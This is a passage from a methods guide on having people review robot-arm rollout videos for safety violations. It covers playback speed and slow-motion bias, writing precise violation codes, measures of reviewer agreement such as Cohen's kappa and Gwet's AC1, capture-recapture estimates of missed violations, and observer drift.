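Later experiments mostly support Caruso and colleagues. Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, found that ratings of intent for basketball fouls rose as the video slowed to a half and then a quarter of real speed. Displaying the speed on the video lowered the ratings overall, but they still rose as the video slowed. Schütz, Betsch and Plessner (2026), in *The impact of video speed on intention attribution*, ran four experiments with 81 to 104 participants each and also found that slower video increased judged intent, first with animated stick figures and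 then with real sports footage.

Small changes in speed seem to matter much less. In *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias the responsibility judgments*, Ribatti, Lanciano and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people a video of an assault on a bus at speeds from 0.88 to 1.12 times normal. Speed had no overall effect on how they judged intent or accountability.

Slow motion therefore probably makes actions look more deliberate to people without special training, while the evidence on elite officials is mixed. Most reviewers of robot footage are closer to the untrained group. They shouldn't be judging a robot's intent, but the same impression could affect related judgments, such as whether the arm had enough time to stop.

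### Judging severity at normal speed

In football, IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* allows slow motion mainly for facts, such as where a player was or which part of the body made contact, and calls for normal speed when officials judge an offence's intensity. The Premier League's *Serious foul play* gives the same advice for bad tackles. Mather and Breivik think football could relax this restriction, but following it would take a robotics laboratory almost no time, since reviewers would only need to replay a few seconds at normal speed.

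Slow motion can still affect how a reviewer sees a video after they return to normal speed. Mather and Breivik cite earlier experiments in which real-time action looked up to 30% faster after people had watched slow motion for a while. In their own study, officials who saw the slow clip before the real-time clip were more likely to call the contact heavy than those who saw the real-time clip first. The order did not significantly affect their judgments of intent or their choice of card.

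Fast playback has the opposite after-effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Too Fast, Too Slow* describes experiments in which normal-speed video looked too slow to people who had just watched sped-up video. A reviewer who drops from 8× to normal speed may therefore judge a hard knock to be gentler than it was. Vision researchers at the University of Lincoln, commenting on the experiments by Caruso and colleagues, advise keeping slow-motion viewing as short as possible and avoiding repeats.

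Reviewers who know that a video is altered still have trouble correcting for it. As *Time and video speed perception* sets out, the real duration of an event is

real duration = duration on screen × playback speed

An arm that takes two seconds to cross the table takes eight in a video played at quarter speed. A reviewer who thinks the video is playing at half speed would estimate four seconds and judge the arm to be half as fast as it was. *From slow motion to time lapse* (2025) reports that viewers overestimate the playback speed of slow-motion video, as in this example, and underestimate that of time lapse. The playback speed should therefore appear on screen.

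The safest approach is for reviewers to record how severe an event looks at normal speed before they open slow motion. *What training do video assistant referees receive?*, from the refereeing newsletter Refsplaining, points out that officials may not know whether slow motion was a good idea until they have already seen it. If a reviewer needed slow motion to notice the event, a second person who has seen only the normal-speed clip can rate its severity.

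### Speeds for the vase

For many rules, these results support a simple procedure in which reviewers scan at a speed the laboratory has tested, slow down to determine whether and where contact occurred, and judge severity at normal speed. For the vase, the scan is the weak point, because a reviewer will slow down only after noticing something suspicious.

Suppose a 40-millisecond touch sets the vase rocking for half a second. At 4×, the rocking lasts 125 milliseconds on screen, which gives the reviewer a reasonable chance of noticing it and going back. At 16×, it lasts only 31 milliseconds. If the touch leaves the vase still, a reviewer who is scanning is unlikely to notice the touch even at 4×.

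For such contacts, the arm's position should determine when the video slows down. If the arm is near the vase for five seconds of each one-minute rollout, playing those five seconds at quarter speed takes 20 seconds, and playing the other 55 at 4× takes about 14. All 1,000 rollouts then take about nine and a half hours, compared with 17 at normal speed, and each contact stays on screen for 160 milliseconds. No study has measured how many slowed contacts reviewers would catch, though the race-walking viewers reported most flights that lasted 60 milliseconds or more.

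Violations of the clearance rule are slightly easier to catch during the scan. A hand that moves at 0.5 meters per second and passes 3 cm from the vase is inside the 5 cm limit for 160 milliseconds. At 4×, the violation is on screen for only 40 milliseconds, so the reviewer also needs slow playback near the vase for this rule. To decide whether the hand came too close, the reviewer should pause on the frame where it is closest and compare the gap with a 5 cm mark. Slow motion alone might make a 6 cm gap look dangerous, because the hand seems to linger beside the vase.

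Both rules apply regardless of how severe the breach was. A light touch and a hard knock both break the contact rule, so returning to normal speed doesn't change the verdict. Normal speed becomes useful when the laboratory has to decide which violations to fix first.

Before adopting 4× for the rest of the video, the laboratory should test it on rollouts with known violations, using the kind of comparison that was lost in Hawaiʻi. Stahl and Carnes proposed a better design for a future study. Different reviewers would watch 60 hauls at all three speeds, and all three reviewers would watch another 60 hauls at each speed. For robots, the test set should also include safe rollouts, so that the laboratory can see whether false alarms rise with playback speed.

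## Writing the rules and measuring whether reviewers agree

Even with clear footage at the right speed, reviewers can disagree if they have different ideas of what counts as a violation. If they are asked to check that the arm was "careful around the vase", one may flag a fast pass at 10 cm while another accepts a slow pass at 2 cm. A laboratory can reduce this disagreement by turning each rule into a *code*, a definition precise enough for different people to apply in the same way. It can measure the disagreement that remains by having two reviewers judge the same rollouts separately.

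### From "be careful" to a usable code

Researchers who code behavior from video usually start by watching a lot of it. *Methodological considerations for observational coding of eating and feeding behaviors* recommends doing this before drafting a code, then describing both what counts as the behavior and what doesn't. For instance, coders counting bites of food would not count a sip of water.

"Be careful around the vase" could become this code for the 5 cm rule:

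| Part of the code | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The arm, the gripper or a carried object comes closer than 5 cm to the vase |
| Start | The first frame in which the gap is narrower than the 5 cm mark |
| End | The first frame in which the gap is at least 5 cm again; if it narrows again within one second, the same event continues |
| Borderline gaps | If the gap is within half a centimeter of the mark, choose "close to the limit" and someone will check the position log |
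| Exclusions | Contact with the vase (use the contact rule); shadows and reflections; anything after a person moves the vase |
| Severity | 1 = at least 3 cm; 2 = at least 1 cm but under 3 cm; 3 = under 1 cm |
| Unable to tell | No view shows the gap; note when it was hidden and what hid it |

The rule should define the end of an event as carefully as the start. An arm hovering at the limit might cross the 5 cm mark four times in two seconds, and without a rule for joining them, one reviewer would record four events and another would record one. Severity has its own line so that it doesn't influence the verdict. A reviewer who thinks a 4 cm gap is harmless can give it the lowest severity but still has to record a violation.

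*RoboGaze* (2026) has unusually thorough rules for when a label does not apply. The study tested whether AI models can find errors in robot videos, and people first annotated 914 clips made by video-generating models. In such clips, a robot's hand may pass through a cup, or an object may vanish. The researchers defined 30 types of failure and gave each a rule for when to use a different type in similar-looking cases. For example, annotators could record that one solid object had passed through another only if they saw an apparent intersection. If something hid the contact, they had to record "occlusion". A reviewer faces the same choice when the arm covers the vase. The scheme leaves out safety, so other researchers can copy the procedure, but the study doesn't estimate how many safety violations reviewers catch.

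Three of the 30 failure types mean that the video doesn't show enough to judge, and they account for 113 of the 1,847 failures recorded. Two of the three are in the visual quality group, where annotators agreed less than in any other group. People may therefore disagree about whether a view is good enough, just as they disagree about what it shows. "Unable to tell" needs a definition too, such as "the arm hid the gap for three or more frames while it was within 20 cm of the vase".

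Finer categories tend to reduce agreement. Mitchell (1979), in *Interobserver Agreement, Reliability, and Generalizability of Data Collected in Observational Studies*, describes an experiment in which observers used a four-category system more accurately than an eight-category one. In *A software‐based observational coding approach*, a study of children's behavior at the dentist, coders mixed up some pairs of codes, such as "shaking foot" and "shaking leg", so the researchers merged them. When two of the senior annotators for *RoboGaze* had marked the same failure, they agreed on which of six broad groups it belonged to 84% of the time, but on which of 30 types only 60% of the time. The three pairs of types they confused most already had written exclusions. A laboratory should probably keep a distinction only if it affects what happens next. For example, one code can cover both the gripper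 and the carried object coming too close if people would respond the same way to either.

Reviewers also need a way to record a problem that no code covers, such as a robot knocking over a lamp when every rule is about the vase. Annotators for *RoboGaze* used this option 73 times. A senior reviewer found that 52 cases fitted an existing type once someone applied the exclusions properly, nine were normal behavior or annotators' mistakes, and 12 were outside the scheme. The option is therefore also useful for finding trouble applying the rules, which accounted for most of these entries.

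The researchers then asked people who had never seen the scheme to describe the failures in 40 clips in their own words. Of the 96 descriptions, 92 fitted at least one of the 30 types. This is also a good test for safety codes, because reviewers who have learned a list of rules may stop noticing anything that isn't on it.

### Training, two passes and a written way to settle disputes

*RoboGaze* used seven annotators with technical backgrounds, who received four hours of training and then all worked through 30 calibration clips. The researchers wrote an exclusion for each pair of types that the annotators confused, and finalized the rules before anyone labeled the study's main clips. Two annotators then labeled each clip from scratch, without seeing each other's work. They saw only the video and the task instruction, so knowing which model had made the clip couldn't sway them. A senior annotator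 combined the two sets of labels.

Annotators watched each clip once to understand it and again to look for failures, then moved slowly through each suspect passage to mark its start and end to a tenth of a second. One pass took about 24 times the length of the video. At that rate, the laboratory's 1,000 one-minute rollouts would take 400 hours per pass, compared with about nine and a half hours for a scan that slows down only near the vase. The laboratory could reserve the full procedure for calibration clips and rollouts that someone has already flagged.

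Combining two sets of labels requires a rule for deciding when two people have marked the same event. *RoboGaze* uses the overlap between the two marked periods:

overlap = time that both annotators marked ÷ time that at least one marked

If the periods marked by two reviewers have an overlap of at least 0.6, the senior annotator merges them into one event that covers both. Otherwise they count as separate events. For example, if one reviewer marks a clearance violation from 12.0 to 14.0 seconds and another marks it from 12.4 to 14.2, the periods share 1.6 of the 2.2 seconds they cover together. That is an overlap of 0.73, so they become one event.

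This works badly for very short events. If two reviewers mark the same touch at 12.0–12.2 and 12.1–12.3 seconds, the overlap is only 0.33, and the touch is counted as two. A time tolerance works better for touches. *Reciprocity in Interaction*, a video study of infants, required coders' times to be within one second of each other for a momentary event and within three seconds for a longer state. *Direct Observation of the Behaviour of Females with Rett Syndrome* allowed five seconds. Five seconds would be too long for the vase, because the arm may be near it for only five seconds in total, so two reviewers who noticed different touches would appear to agree.

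The senior annotator for *RoboGaze* also followed written rules for other disagreements. If only one annotator had marked a failure, the senior annotator watched the clip again. If two severity scores differed by one point, the senior annotator averaged them, and if they differed by more, rated the event again. The researchers rounded averaged scores up when counting severe failures, which is the safer choice. But these rules apply only to disagreements, so they would not prompt anyone to look for a failure that both annotators missed.

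### Cohen's kappa for the vase

Suppose reviewers D and E separately watch the 1,000 vase rollouts, of which 20 contain a violation. Each flags 14 of the 20, and neither raises a false alarm. They have ten flags in common.

| | E flags | E passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D flags | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| D passes | 4 | 982 | 986 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

They give the same verdict on 992 rollouts, so their agreement is 99.2%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement they would reach by chance if each handed out the same number of flags at random:

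κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance that both would flag a rollout is 0.014 × 0.014, and the chance that both would pass it is 0.986 × 0.986. These add up to 0.9724. Kappa is (0.992 − 0.9724) ÷ (1 − 0.9724), or about 0.71. On a widely used scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, yet each reviewer missed 30% of the violations.

Agreement on flagged rollouts is more informative. Of the 18 rollouts that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged ten (56%). When one reviewer flagged a rollout, the other also flagged it 71% of the time.

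That second figure is almost the same as kappa, and for rare violations it always will be if both reviewers raise the same number of flags, which gives kappa a fairly simple meaning. As the number of rollouts that both reviewers pass grows, kappa approaches a limit. *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives such a limit for the case where all the disagreements go in one direction. If the laboratory added 9,000 uneventful rollouts that D and E both passed, their agreement would rise to 99.9% and their kappa would stay at about 0.71.

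### Why the same reviewers can have a different kappa

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. The table shows this for two different batches, each judged by the same two hypothetical reviewers. Both have the same rates as reviewer A, who catches 70% of violations and flags 10% of safe rollouts, and they make their mistakes independently. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

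| Prevalence | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The reviewers are equally good in both rows. When violations become rare, their agreement rises and their kappa collapses.

Critics consider this a defect of kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Both answered "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and their kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the data to 27 shared "yes" answers and 26 shared "no" answers, with the same seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

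*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* raises the deeper objection that kappa's model of chance is unrealistic because it treats reviewers as if they were always guessing. Kappa gives no credit to two experts who pass nearly every rollout because they recognize that nearly every rollout is safe.

AC1 assumes that chance agreement is small when one verdict dominates. It replaces kappa's chance agreement with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of rollouts that the reviewers flag. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two measures on interviewers' diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. Prevalence affected AC1 less than kappa among these patients. Gwet, who devised AC1, co-wrote the paper.

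Kappa's low values are defensible, though. In the 2% batch, each of the two reviewers flags about 112 rollouts. They have about 20 flagged rollouts in common, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if they had flagged at random. One reviewer's flag therefore only weakly predicts the other's, and a kappa of 0.07 reflects that. Kappa also gives a score of zero to reviewer A paired with the person who never opened a file, whereas AC1 would give that pair 0.87.

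Mitchell's account of reliability supports this defense. Reliability in Mitchell's sense is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between the things observed:

reliability = true variation ÷ (true variation + error)

If the error is 10, reliability is 0.80 when the true variation is 40, but only 0.50 when the true variation is 10. If every child in a classroom wears red shoes, two observers will agree perfectly about shoe color, but Mitchell points out that their records don't distinguish one child from another. A batch with few violations is similar, because its rollouts hardly differ in whether they contain a violation.

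For safety review, kappa's defenders have the better argument, since the purpose of the work is to find the few unsafe rollouts. But the critics are right that kappa values from batches with different prevalence aren't comparable. Annotators for *RoboGaze* reached a kappa of 0.74 on whether a clip contained a failure, but 77% of the clips did. The same annotators might score much lower on the laboratory's rollouts. Their kappa fell from 0.77 on clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 on clips longer than 80 seconds. Longer clips are probably harder to judge, but they also allow more time for failures, so higher prevalence could explain some of the drop.

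A laboratory can avoid most of the dispute by publishing the four counts in the table for D and E, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. Because kappa is so strict about rare behavior, the study of Rett syndrome took a step in this direction by also reporting agreement separately for when a behavior occurred and when it didn't.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The counts for D and E also allow a rough estimate of how many violations neither of them found. E found 14 violations, and D found ten of those, which suggests that D's hit rate is about 71%. If D's own 14 flags are 71% of all the violations, there must be about 20:

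estimated total = D's flags × E's flags ÷ shared flags = 14 × 14 ÷ 10 = 19.6

D and E found 18 different violations between them, so they probably missed about two. In this example that is correct.

The method is called capture-recapture. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses it to estimate how many deaths are missing from two separate sets of records. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version for small samples that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. This version gives 19.5 for D and E. The estimate is imprecise with so few violations, and a common way of calculating a 95% interval gives a range of zero to eight for the number that both missed.

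False alarms can make the estimate far too high. If D and E had each wrongly flagged five more rollouts, with no overlap, the formula would give 19 × 19 ÷ 10, or about 36 violations. Someone therefore has to confirm the flags before applying the formula, ideally from a sensor log.

The formula also assumes that the reviewers miss violations independently, so D is equally likely to catch a violation whether or not E caught it. Having them work separately doesn't ensure this, because some violations are harder to see than others.

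Suppose ten of the 20 violations are obvious enough that every reviewer catches them, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching each of the other ten. Each reviewer still finds 14 on average, but the two now have about 11.6 in common because both always find the obvious ones. The formula gives 14 × 14 ÷ 11.6, or about 17 violations in total. Together the two reviewers find 16.4 on average, so they would conclude that they had missed about half a violation instead of the actual 3.6.

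The estimate gets worse when the arm hides a contact from the camera. If six of the 20 violations are invisible and both reviewers catch the other 14, the formula gives a total of 14 × 14 ÷ 14 = 14, which implies that the reviewers missed none.

Disease surveillance has the same problem. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, the researchers expected every source to miss mild cases of whooping cough more often than severe ones, so they chose an estimator meant to give a lower bound. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested five estimators in eight simulated scenarios, and each was biased in at least one. A laboratory should read its estimate as a minimum. If D and E seem to have missed two violations, they probably missed at least two, leaving aside the wide margin of error.

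*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because two aren't enough to show whether they depend on each other. A third reviewer would help show whether some violations are harder for everyone to detect, but would have the same blocked view as the first two. A force sensor would be a better third source because it misses different violations.

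### More than two reviewers, and ratings on a scale

Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers who sort the same rollouts into categories. If five reviewers each watch a different but overlapping part of the 1,000 rollouts, *Krippendorff's alpha* is more suitable:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of reviewers and handles missing verdicts. It can also treat severity ratings of 1 and 3 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. *RoboGaze* reports an alpha of 0.58 for its annotators' severity ratings on a five-point scale. An annotator who didn't mark an event was counted as disagreeing about its severity, so the figure doesn't isolate agreement on the severity of events that both annotators noticed.

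When reviewers record a measurement, such as the narrowest gap in centimeters, the usual measure of agreement is an *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how much of the variation in the measurements comes from real differences between rollouts. It has several versions, and the laboratory has to choose one that fits how it will use the measurements.

The first choice is whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement. A rule with a fixed limit needs a measure of absolute agreement. Mitchell gives the example of two observers who time how long a teacher attends to a child, one of them with a slow watch. Their times rise and fall together but almost never match. Similarly, if one reviewer always reads gaps as 1 cm wider than they are, a consistency measure would not detect the error, and that reviewer would pass a gap that is too narrow by reading 4.8 cm as 5.8 cm.

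The second choice is whether to report the reliability of one reviewer or of an average across reviewers. An average of three people's measurements is usually more reliable than any single measurement. If three people measure the gap in a test set but only one will measure it in everyday review, the laboratory should report the single-reviewer figure.

### Agreement after the disputes are gone

Removing disputed rollouts can make weak reviewers look perfect. D and E disagreed on eight rollouts, all of which contained real violations. If the laboratory drops those eight, the reviewers agree on all of the remaining 992 and their kappa is 1. If it then uses their shared verdicts as the reference label, each reviewer appears to have caught all ten violations in the reference, although each one's true hit rate is 70%.

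Researchers sometimes drop disputed verdicts. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* removed conflicting reviewer verdicts before analyzing accuracy, much as *LPS-Bench* did. Leaving out every rollout that someone marked "unable to tell" has a similar effect.

Discussion also brings agreement to 100%, whatever the reviewers decide. If D and E discuss the eight disputed rollouts and accept every flag, they catch 18 of the 20 violations in their final labels, but if they reject every flag, they catch only ten.

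Adjudication is still worth using because it can improve the labels. But a laboratory should calculate agreement from the verdicts reviewers gave before they talked, as *RoboGaze* does, and keep those verdicts on file. Agreement before discussion is also the relevant figure for any rollout that only one person will watch. To measure the reliability of the adjudicated labels, the laboratory would need a second pair of reviewers and a second adjudicator to repeat the whole process on the same rollouts without seeing the first team's results.

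## Keeping reviewers' standards from drifting

Agreement figures from a calibration exercise describe how reviewers worked during that exercise. A laboratory then relies on the same people for months, often while they work alone. *Observer drift* is a change in how reviewers apply the same rules after training ends. Researchers use the term for three different problems:

- Reviewers become less accurate as soon as they believe nobody is checking.
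- One reviewer's standard shifts gradually. Someone who flagged every gap under 5 cm in January may pass a gap of 4.5 cm in June.
- A whole team's standard shifts together. Hillen and colleagues, in *Guidelines for reporting research using Systematic Coding of Observed human Behaviour (SCOBe)*, call this *consensual drift* when coders adjust their interpretations to agree with one another.

### What happens when checking stops

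In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) trained 18 students to code a video of mothers and children in a living room. The code had 19 categories for what a person did and seven for how others reacted. Two experimenters had already coded each five-minute segment separately, then replayed the passages where they differed until they agreed on a single record. A student's accuracy was the number of entries that matched this record, divided by matches plus errors.

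Training took four or five daily sessions of about an hour. An experimenter stopped the tape at difficult passages, explained mistakes and told students their scores. Students moved on once they had averaged at least 70% for two days in a row. Six others never mastered the code and left the study.

The experimenters then gave three groups of six students different instructions. They told one group that nobody would check their work, and another that a random 20% of the coding sheets would be checked after the study. The last group expected announced checks, which took place in the third and sixth of the seven remaining sessions. Whatever the students had been told, the experimenters scored everyone in every session.

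Taplin and Reid report that average accuracy fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% in the next session. It fell in all three groups, then stayed between 57% and 71%. The group that expected announced checks was more accurate on check days than on the days around them, while the other groups showed no significant rise in those sessions.

The prospect of a random check made no significant difference. With only six students per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and students may not have worried much about a check that would happen after they had finished.

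Part of the 16-point drop may have been unrelated to checking. Students left training right after two good days, and some of those scores were probably high by chance. They also watched the segments in the order of filming, so the later ones may have been harder. Accuracy tended to be lower on segments that needed a greater variety of codes (r = −0.52). But neither explanation accounts for the rise on announced check days, so some of the drop probably came from students trying less hard, which they could reverse when they chose to.

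An earlier experiment, Reid (1970), *Reliability assessment of observation data*, found a larger drop. Observers used a 33-category code after a median of six hours' training. Every observer's accuracy fell on the first day of secret checks, by an average of 25 percentage points.

Reid and DeMaster (1972), in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, secretly checked people observing preschool children in person. One pair believed they were watching different children and nobody could check them, but for part of each session they were watching the same child. Their agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day, and never rose above 42% after that. Two other pairs, who expected announced checks, agreed 57% to 66% of the time on most unannounced days, compared with 76% and 72% on the two announced days.

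Those two pairs also happened to attend a lecture that described Reid's experiment, including the secret checks. Later that day their agreement rose almost to the level required in training, but it dropped again the next day. Reminding reviewers that someone may be checking probably won't keep them careful for long.

Announced checks have another weakness: observers can adjust their standard to suit the person checking. *Measuring the reliability of observational data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973) demonstrated this with two assessors who used different versions of a code for disruptive classroom behavior. When observers knew which assessor would check them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other, who was scoring the same sessions. When they didn't know about any check, they agreed substantially less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behavior than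 either. In a safety review, such under-recording would mean missed violations.

In *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment*, Kent and colleagues (1977) had 12 observers code classroom video for 22 days. Agreement was considerably higher when observers knew when and by whom they would be checked. It was also higher when nobody was present to prevent cheating, and when the researchers compared observers only with others in their own group. Review software can prevent the simplest form of cheating by hiding each reviewer's verdicts from the others.

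### How a team can agree more and become less accurate

Reviewers who learn only whether they agree with each other may move further from the correct verdict. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* tested this with observers working in pairs:

| Feedback to the pair | Agreement within the pair | Agreement with the reference record |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with each other and with the reference record | Rose | Rose |
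| Agreement with each other only | Rose | Fell |
| None | Fell | Fell |

Anyone who looked only at agreement within pairs would have thought the pairs in the middle row were improving. Observers in every condition also agreed more with their own partner than with members of other pairs.

In Wildman's *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* (1974), sixteen students learned a nine-category code for disruptive behavior in pairs and used it to code videos of nursery-school children. Agreement was again higher within pairs, averaging 70%, than between them, at 62%. Half of the pairs learned from a graduate student whose ratings served as the standard, while the other half worked out the code for themselves. Both groups reached 66% agreement, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior. Wildman advises observers to take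 questions to one trainer or standard instead of consulting each other.

The same thing could happen with the vase. Suppose two reviewers catch all 20 violations at first, but both gradually start to accept any gap over 4 cm. If five of the violations have gaps between 4 and 5 cm, both reviewers will now catch the same 15. Their agreement is still 100%, but their hit rate has fallen to 75%.

### Observers who did not get worse

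Trained observers can avoid drift. *Coding of interactions* (Fagot and Hagan, 1986) describes eight observers who trained for 150 hours to code young children's interactions. They then met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases, receive feedback and refine procedures. Their agreement was no lower in secret checks than in announced ones.

| Study | Code | Preparation | Result of secret checks |
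|---|---|---|---|
| Reid | 33 categories | Median of 6 hours | Accuracy 25 points lower than in training |
| Taplin and Reid | 26 categories | 4 or 5 sessions of about an hour | Accuracy 16 points lower than in training |
| Romanczyk and colleagues | 9 categories | At least three months' training and experience | Agreement fell by more than in Reid's study |
| Reid and DeMaster, unchecked pair | 33 categories | Three weeks | Agreement 55 points lower than in training |
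| Wildman | 9 categories | 7 hours | Agreement about 5 points lower than in announced checks |
| Fagot and Hagan | Complex | 150 hours, then weekly meetings | No decline in agreement |

The number of categories does not explain these differences, since observers with nine categories had a bigger drop than observers with 33. Nor does experience alone, because Romanczyk and colleagues' observers had at least three months of experience. The Oregon observers also received regular feedback after training, which is a plausible reason for their better results. But the Oregon project changed the training, the equipment and the supervision together, so its results don't show which of these changes mattered.

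Agreement in the Oregon study could also have stayed high while the observers drifted together, for example if a weekly meeting led all eight to interpret a code in the same new way. Meetings are less likely to cause this kind of drift when the director settles questions by replaying reference clips than when the group votes.

Wildman's small difference deserves some weight because announced and secret checks took place within the same sessions, in random order, so the effect of checking isn't mixed up with the end of training or with harder video. The comparison may still understate the effect, since reviewers may stay careful for ten minutes after an announced check.

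### Do a few physical rules drift less?

Most of these studies used coding schemes for social behavior, while a reviewer of the vase rollouts has only two rules to apply. The link between complexity and accuracy in Taplin and Reid's study suggests that this reviewer should be more accurate than the observers in those studies. A video study of toothbrushing supports this for some physical rules but not for others.

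In *Good role models?*, Deinzer, Shankar-Subramanian and colleagues (2021) recorded 66 parents brushing their teeth. Two examiners separately timed how long the brush touched the teeth, and their times matched almost perfectly (intraclass correlation above 0.999). One of them also classified each brushing movement as horizontal, vertical, circular or another type. That examiner had passed a calibration test, but when a colleague recoded ten randomly chosen videos, the comparison showed that the classifications had drifted, even though the video analysis had taken only about two months.

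The same person was therefore consistent on one physical code and drifted on another. It is usually obvious whether a brush is touching the teeth, but a circular movement can look much like a vertical one. The rule against touching the vase resembles the contact code. A 5 cm limit judged by eye is more like the movement code, as are severity ratings and decisions about when to answer "unable to tell". A mark in the picture or a position log should make reviewers less likely to drift on the 5 cm limit.

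But simple rules don't stop people from watching less carefully. Two of the fisheries reviewers in Hawaiʻi skipped parts of the video against instructions, and someone who skips the moment of contact will miss it however clear the rule is. Brushing also keeps the brush on the teeth for far longer than 40 milliseconds, so the near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that reviewers would agree about touches that brief.

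*Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* (Nicklin, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for drift over a longer period. One coder analyzed volleyball matches for nine months and each month re-coded one of that month's matches at least a week later. Kappa was at least 0.99 every month for identifying which skill a player used, such as a serve or a block. For the type of serve, it varied from 0.48 to 0.96 but did not steadily decline.

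The researchers conclude that the coder did not drift, but their design could easily have missed a slow shift because the two codings of each match were close together. If a reviewer's idea of 5 cm shrank by 1 mm a month, nobody would notice the change in a monthly comparison, but after nine months the reviewer would be passing gaps of 4.1 cm. Nicklin and colleagues acknowledge that they could have re-coded the first match at the end of the study, which would have been a better test.

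### Finding drift in the records

A laboratory should therefore check reviewers against a fixed reference set. Before routine review begins, it can choose clips whose correct answers are known from sensor logs, including clear violations, clearly safe runs, and runs with gaps just on either side of the limit. Every month, it then mixes some of these clips into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are. The next section covers using planted clips to keep reviewers alert when violations are rare.

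Reviewers may remember a distinctive clip, so the laboratory needs enough clips to avoid repeating them often, and enough of the clips need to contain violations. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Non-Specialist Observers in the Behavioural Assessment*, a study of elephant behavior, observers watched 19 to 21 videos twice, which was too few for useful estimates on rare behaviors such as trunk swinging. According to the study, high agreement between observers can also hide variation in one person's performance, which is a reason to compare each reviewer's verdicts with that reviewer's earlier ones.

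In *Comment to J. Rojahn*, Ellgring calls it reasonable to require more than 90% agreement between observers and then more than 80% consistency in each observer over time. For safety review, these thresholds are meaningful only on a set of videos with many violations, because both percentages are inflated when violations are rare.

A table of the changes is more useful than a single percentage. *Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility in Observational-Coding Research* recommends such tables, called agreement matrices, because the errors outside the diagonal show where a coder has drifted. In this invented example, a reviewer judged the same 60 clips in January and June:

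| January verdict | June: violation | June: close to the limit | June: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Close to the limit | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The reviewer gave the same verdict on 47 of the 60 clips (78%). Of the 13 verdicts that changed, 12 became more lenient. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand. Mangold International, which makes coding software, explains that when disagreements between two coders run mostly one way, the coders are applying different thresholds. The same reasoning suggests that this reviewer applied a more lenient threshold in June than in January.

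None of the January violations were marked "safe" in June, which also suggests that the standard changed. A reviewer who had stopped paying attention would probably have missed some clear violations as well as those near the limit.

| Problem | Pattern in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Less care when checks stop | Lower accuracy on hidden checks than on announced ones; misses include clear violations | Keep checks hidden and give reviewers regular feedback |
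| One reviewer's standard shifts | Changes on old clips run mostly one way; disagreements with colleagues increase | Retrain that reviewer on the reference set |
| The team's standard shifts | Reviewers still agree with each other, but all move away from the reference labels in the same direction | Retrain everyone on the reference set |

Feedback should include how well reviewers matched the reference labels, because pairs became less accurate when feedback covered only their agreement with each other. The laboratory should also rotate partners and compare verdicts across pairs. Rotation makes it harder for two people to develop their own version of a rule, but the whole team can still drift together, so the laboratory still needs the reference set.

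Mixing old rollouts with new ones also prevents a change in reviewers' standards from being mistaken for a change in safety. Suppose reviewers flag 4% of an old policy's rollouts in January and 2% of a new policy's in June. The new policy may be safer, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. If reviewers judge both policies' rollouts in June, in random order and without knowing which is which, a change in their standard should affect both policies in much the same way.

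When a check reveals drift, retraining corrects only future verdicts, so earlier ones may need re-coding. Deinzer and colleagues had the examiner's colleague re-code the brushing movements in every video, and a third person then coded ten videos to check the new results. A laboratory can often re-code only some of its rollouts. If a reviewer has become more lenient, the extra errors will be among the rollouts that reviewer passed, so someone else can re-code only those. If the reviewer has become stricter, the flagged rollouts need re-coding instead.

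Re-coding should start earlier than the first failed check, because a slow shift can go undetected for months. The person re-coding can sample one month at a time, working backward until the old verdicts match the reference standard.

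## Rare violations, fatigue and the limits of attention

A reviewer with clear footage and consistent standards can still miss a violation. Most rollouts are safe, so the reviewer comes to expect no violations. Attention may also decline over long sessions, and a reviewer who is watching whether the robot finishes its task may never look at a vase it knocks over.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

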